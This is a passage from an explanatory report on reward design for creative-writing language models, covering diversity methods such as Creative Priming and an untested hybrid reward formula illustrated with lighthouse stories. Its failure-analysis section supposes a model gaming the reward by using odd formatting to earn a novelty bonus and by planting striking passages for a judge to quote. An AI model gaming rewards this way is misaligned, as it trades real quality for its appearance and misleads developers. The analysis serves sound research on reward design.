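Other methods build diversity into pairs of preferred and rejected responses. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) uses the most diverse of the good responses as the preferred one and the least diverse response as the rejected one. In Li, Zhang and colleagues' comparison, this method kept 4.34 distinct answers but had a win rate of 43.5%. Creative Preference Optimization trains on novelty, diversity, surprise and quality together.

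### Creative Priming: training the advice instead of the writer

In *Creative Priming*, Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) argue that directly rewarding creative responses is self-defeating, because a model that earns a reward for a log writes more logs, and they stop being new. They leave the writing model unchanged and train a second model to write a primer, which is short advice on how to approach a particular prompt. When a prompt asked what a time traveller notices first, one primer suggested an object that shouldn't exist in that era, and the response described an obsidian tablet with pulsing metal in its cracks. A primer for the lighthouse prompt might suggest using something the keeper had to write anyway, which could lead to logs, telegrams or letters.

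The primer's reward is the product of several scores. Some measure the responses it leads to, including their quality, how much they vary and, in one version, how far they differ from the untrained model's answers. Others, including one from an LLM judge, rate the primer itself.

Albalak and colleagues then generated 64 responses to each of 100 prompts. They discarded responses that were too close to the untrained model's answers or below its average quality, and counted the distinct ones that remained. DGRPO, a simpler method, multiplies quality by the average distance between responses.

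| Method | Without a reward for deviation | With a reward for deviation |
|---|---|---|
| DGRPO | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| DARLING | 1.8 | 16.4 |
| Creative Priming | 16.1 | 22.8 |

The reward for deviation improved every method on this measure, but it lowered average quality. With it, Creative Priming scored 85.7 for quality and DGRPO scored 77.3, compared with 90.5 for the untrained model. Some of the deviation was superficial. DGRPO tended to give terse answers, and DARLING gave long, heavily formatted ones. Creative Priming changed the style least.

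The experiment also compared two rubrics for the judge that scored the primers. One averaged five positive criteria, such as specificity and thinking strategy. The other started at 100 and subtracted points for faults, such as generic advice. Without a reward for deviation, the fault-based rubric reduced the number of good, distinct responses from 16.1 to 10.4, while their quality stayed about the same. Albalak and colleagues explain that a rubric that only suppresses faults produces safe, clean primers that do little to vary the responses. With a reward for deviation, the two rubrics yielded 22.8 and 21.5 such responses, too close to tell apart.

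This seems to conflict with Tian and colleagues' finding that criteria for flaws improved video scripts more than criteria for qualities did. But they measured overall quality, which a rubric could improve while making responses more alike. The two primer rubrics also had different minimum scores. The fault-based rubric's deductions total at most 42 points, so a primer with every fault would still score 0.58, while the positive rubric's score could fall to 0. The fault-based rubric may have done worse partly because it had less influence on the reward.

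Primers can transfer to stronger models. With primers trained on a small model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 28.5 distinct answers out of 64, up from 2.8, and its quality score rose from 90.2 to 94.3. But a language model judged quality, and each model's answers were compared only with its own earlier ones, so a story told as a log might count as new even if the form is familiar to anyone who reads fiction.

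### A hybrid design

These results suggest a reward in which the rubric only sets a minimum, comparisons measure quality, and novelty earns a limited bonus. The whole design is a proposal, and nobody has tested it. The evidence for its parts comes from different models and tasks, and they may not work well together. The formula is

R = g × q × (1 + 0.5n)

- **g is the floor.** It is 1 if a response meets a few preset criteria and 0 if it doesn't. For the lighthouse prompt, the criteria could be that the response is an intelligible story about the keeper's last night, and that it meets any limits the user set. A name and an ending are not on the list.
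- **q is comparative quality, from 0 to 1.** A judge compares the response with five reference stories, in both orders, and without a list of criteria. The share of these ten comparisons that the response wins is q.
- **n is novelty, from 0 to 1.** It measures how much the response differs in content and form from the other responses in its group and from a fixed collection that includes published stories.

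A panel of experts also checks the system at regular intervals. Suppose the three lighthouse stories have these values:

| Story | g | q | n | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: conventional story | 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.735 |
| B: maintenance log | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.160 |
| C: fluent nonsense | 0 | any | any | 0 |

B would score higher on quality alone, but only by 0.1. With a drift penalty of β = 0.1, that lead would move the model from one log per 45 conventional stories to one per 17. The full lead of 0.425, which includes novelty, would make logs more common than conventional stories, at about 1.6 to 1. But the lead would shrink as logs became more common and so less novel. If both types had a novelty of 0.5, B would lead by only 0.125 (1.0 to 0.875).

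### How much quality the bonus can outweigh

If B's quality q falls while its novelty stays at 0.9, its reward is 1.45q. A's reward of 0.735 is higher only when q is below about 0.51. B can therefore be clearly worse than A, with a quality of 0.55 against 0.7, and still get a higher reward. Some developers would consider that too generous.

Raising the bonus makes the problem worse. Suppose a fourth story, D, consists of weather readings in no particular order. It just passes the floor, but it is weak, with a quality of 0.4 and a novelty of 0.9. The table replaces the 0.5 in the formula with other values:

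| Size of bonus | A's reward | Quality B needs to beat A | D's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.30 | 1.12 |
| 5 | 1.05 | 0.19 | 2.20 |

D overtakes A when the bonus reaches about 1.03. Beyond that point, the model can earn more by writing weak but odd stories than competent ordinary ones. With a bonus of 0.5, the multiplier only ranges from 1 to 1.5, so a story can never beat one with more than 1.5 times its quality. This limit is the main reason to keep the bonus small.

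### A slot for an emergent criterion

A judge that compares whole stories can respond to merits that nobody listed, but it may miss an unfamiliar one. The design could let the judge name one emergent criterion for a response before the comparisons are final. The judge would have to quote the passages that show the merit and explain why they make the story better. For the log, it might quote entries that become shorter and more exact as the keeper becomes more frightened.

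A second judge would then check that the passages exist, that they support the explanation and that the merit hasn't already counted in the comparisons. If the claim passed, q would rise by 0.1. If the comparisons had undervalued the log and given it a q of only 0.45, this increase would raise its reward from 0.65 to 0.80, above A's 0.735. A log with a q of 0.3 would reach only 0.58 even with the increase, so a persuasive explanation couldn't put a story that lost most of its comparisons ahead of A.

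The criterion would apply only to that response, and each new claim would need its own evidence. EvoRubric instead stores successful criteria and reuses them, which risks turning one story's merit into a requirement for the next. A limit of two claims per group would stop the judge from claiming special merit for every story.

Experts would audit a random sample of accepted and rejected claims. They would first rate the stories without seeing the claims, then say whether each claim described a real merit. If the stories with accepted claims weren't rated higher than other stories with the same original q, the developer should close the slot.

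### What the expert panel checks

The panel would rate stories the model wrote before and after training, mixed with published ones, without knowing their sources or rewards. If R rose between two audits while the panel's ratings fell, the developer should go back to an earlier version of the model. If stories that the panel rated equally good received very different rewards depending on their novelty, the developer would need to adjust the bonus or the floor.

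The panel would also have to see several responses to the same prompt. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that mode collapse doesn't show up in scores for single outputs, because each repeated response may be excellent. An expert who read one log could not know that the model had written fifteen more.

### How the design could fail

The floor could reject the stories the design is meant to protect. If the judge always passed A but failed B more than 37% of the time, for not being a proper story, A would earn more on average. A second judge should therefore confirm every failure, and the panel should read a sample of the rejected stories.

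The judge's own taste still affects comparisons. LLM judges sometimes prefer polished machine prose to expert writing, and a judge that gave B 0.5 for quality instead of 0.8 would put it just behind A. Ten comparisons are also too few to measure q precisely, because even if they were independent, the typical error would be about 0.14, more than the difference in q between A and B. Much of this noise should cancel out over many prompts, but the bonus enlarges it for novel stories, so an error of 0.1 in q changes B's reward by 0.145 and A's by 0.105.

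The model could earn the novelty bonus with strange formatting, as some of the models in Albalak and colleagues' tests seem to have done. Measuring novelty on short summaries of each story's plot and form, rather than on the full text, would make this harder, but a summary could lose the quality that made a story original. The model could also learn to insert striking passages for the judge to quote as evidence of an emergent criterion. And if the experts on the panel disliked unfamiliar work, the audits would move the design back towards rewarding conventional work.

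The design would be expensive because a group of 16 stories needs 160 comparisons, while an ordinary rubric needs 16 readings. Using each of 1,000 prompts four times would require 640,000 comparisons. The panel's audits and the checks on the floor, novelty and emergent criteria would add to the cost. A developer could save money by checking the floor first and comparing only the stories that pass.

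As a first test, researchers could train four copies of one model, each with a different reward: an ordinary rubric, g × q, the full formula, and the full formula with the slot for emergent criteria. The same panel would then rate stories from all four for quality and originality. If g × q did as well as the two fuller versions, the bonus and the slot wouldn't be worth adding.
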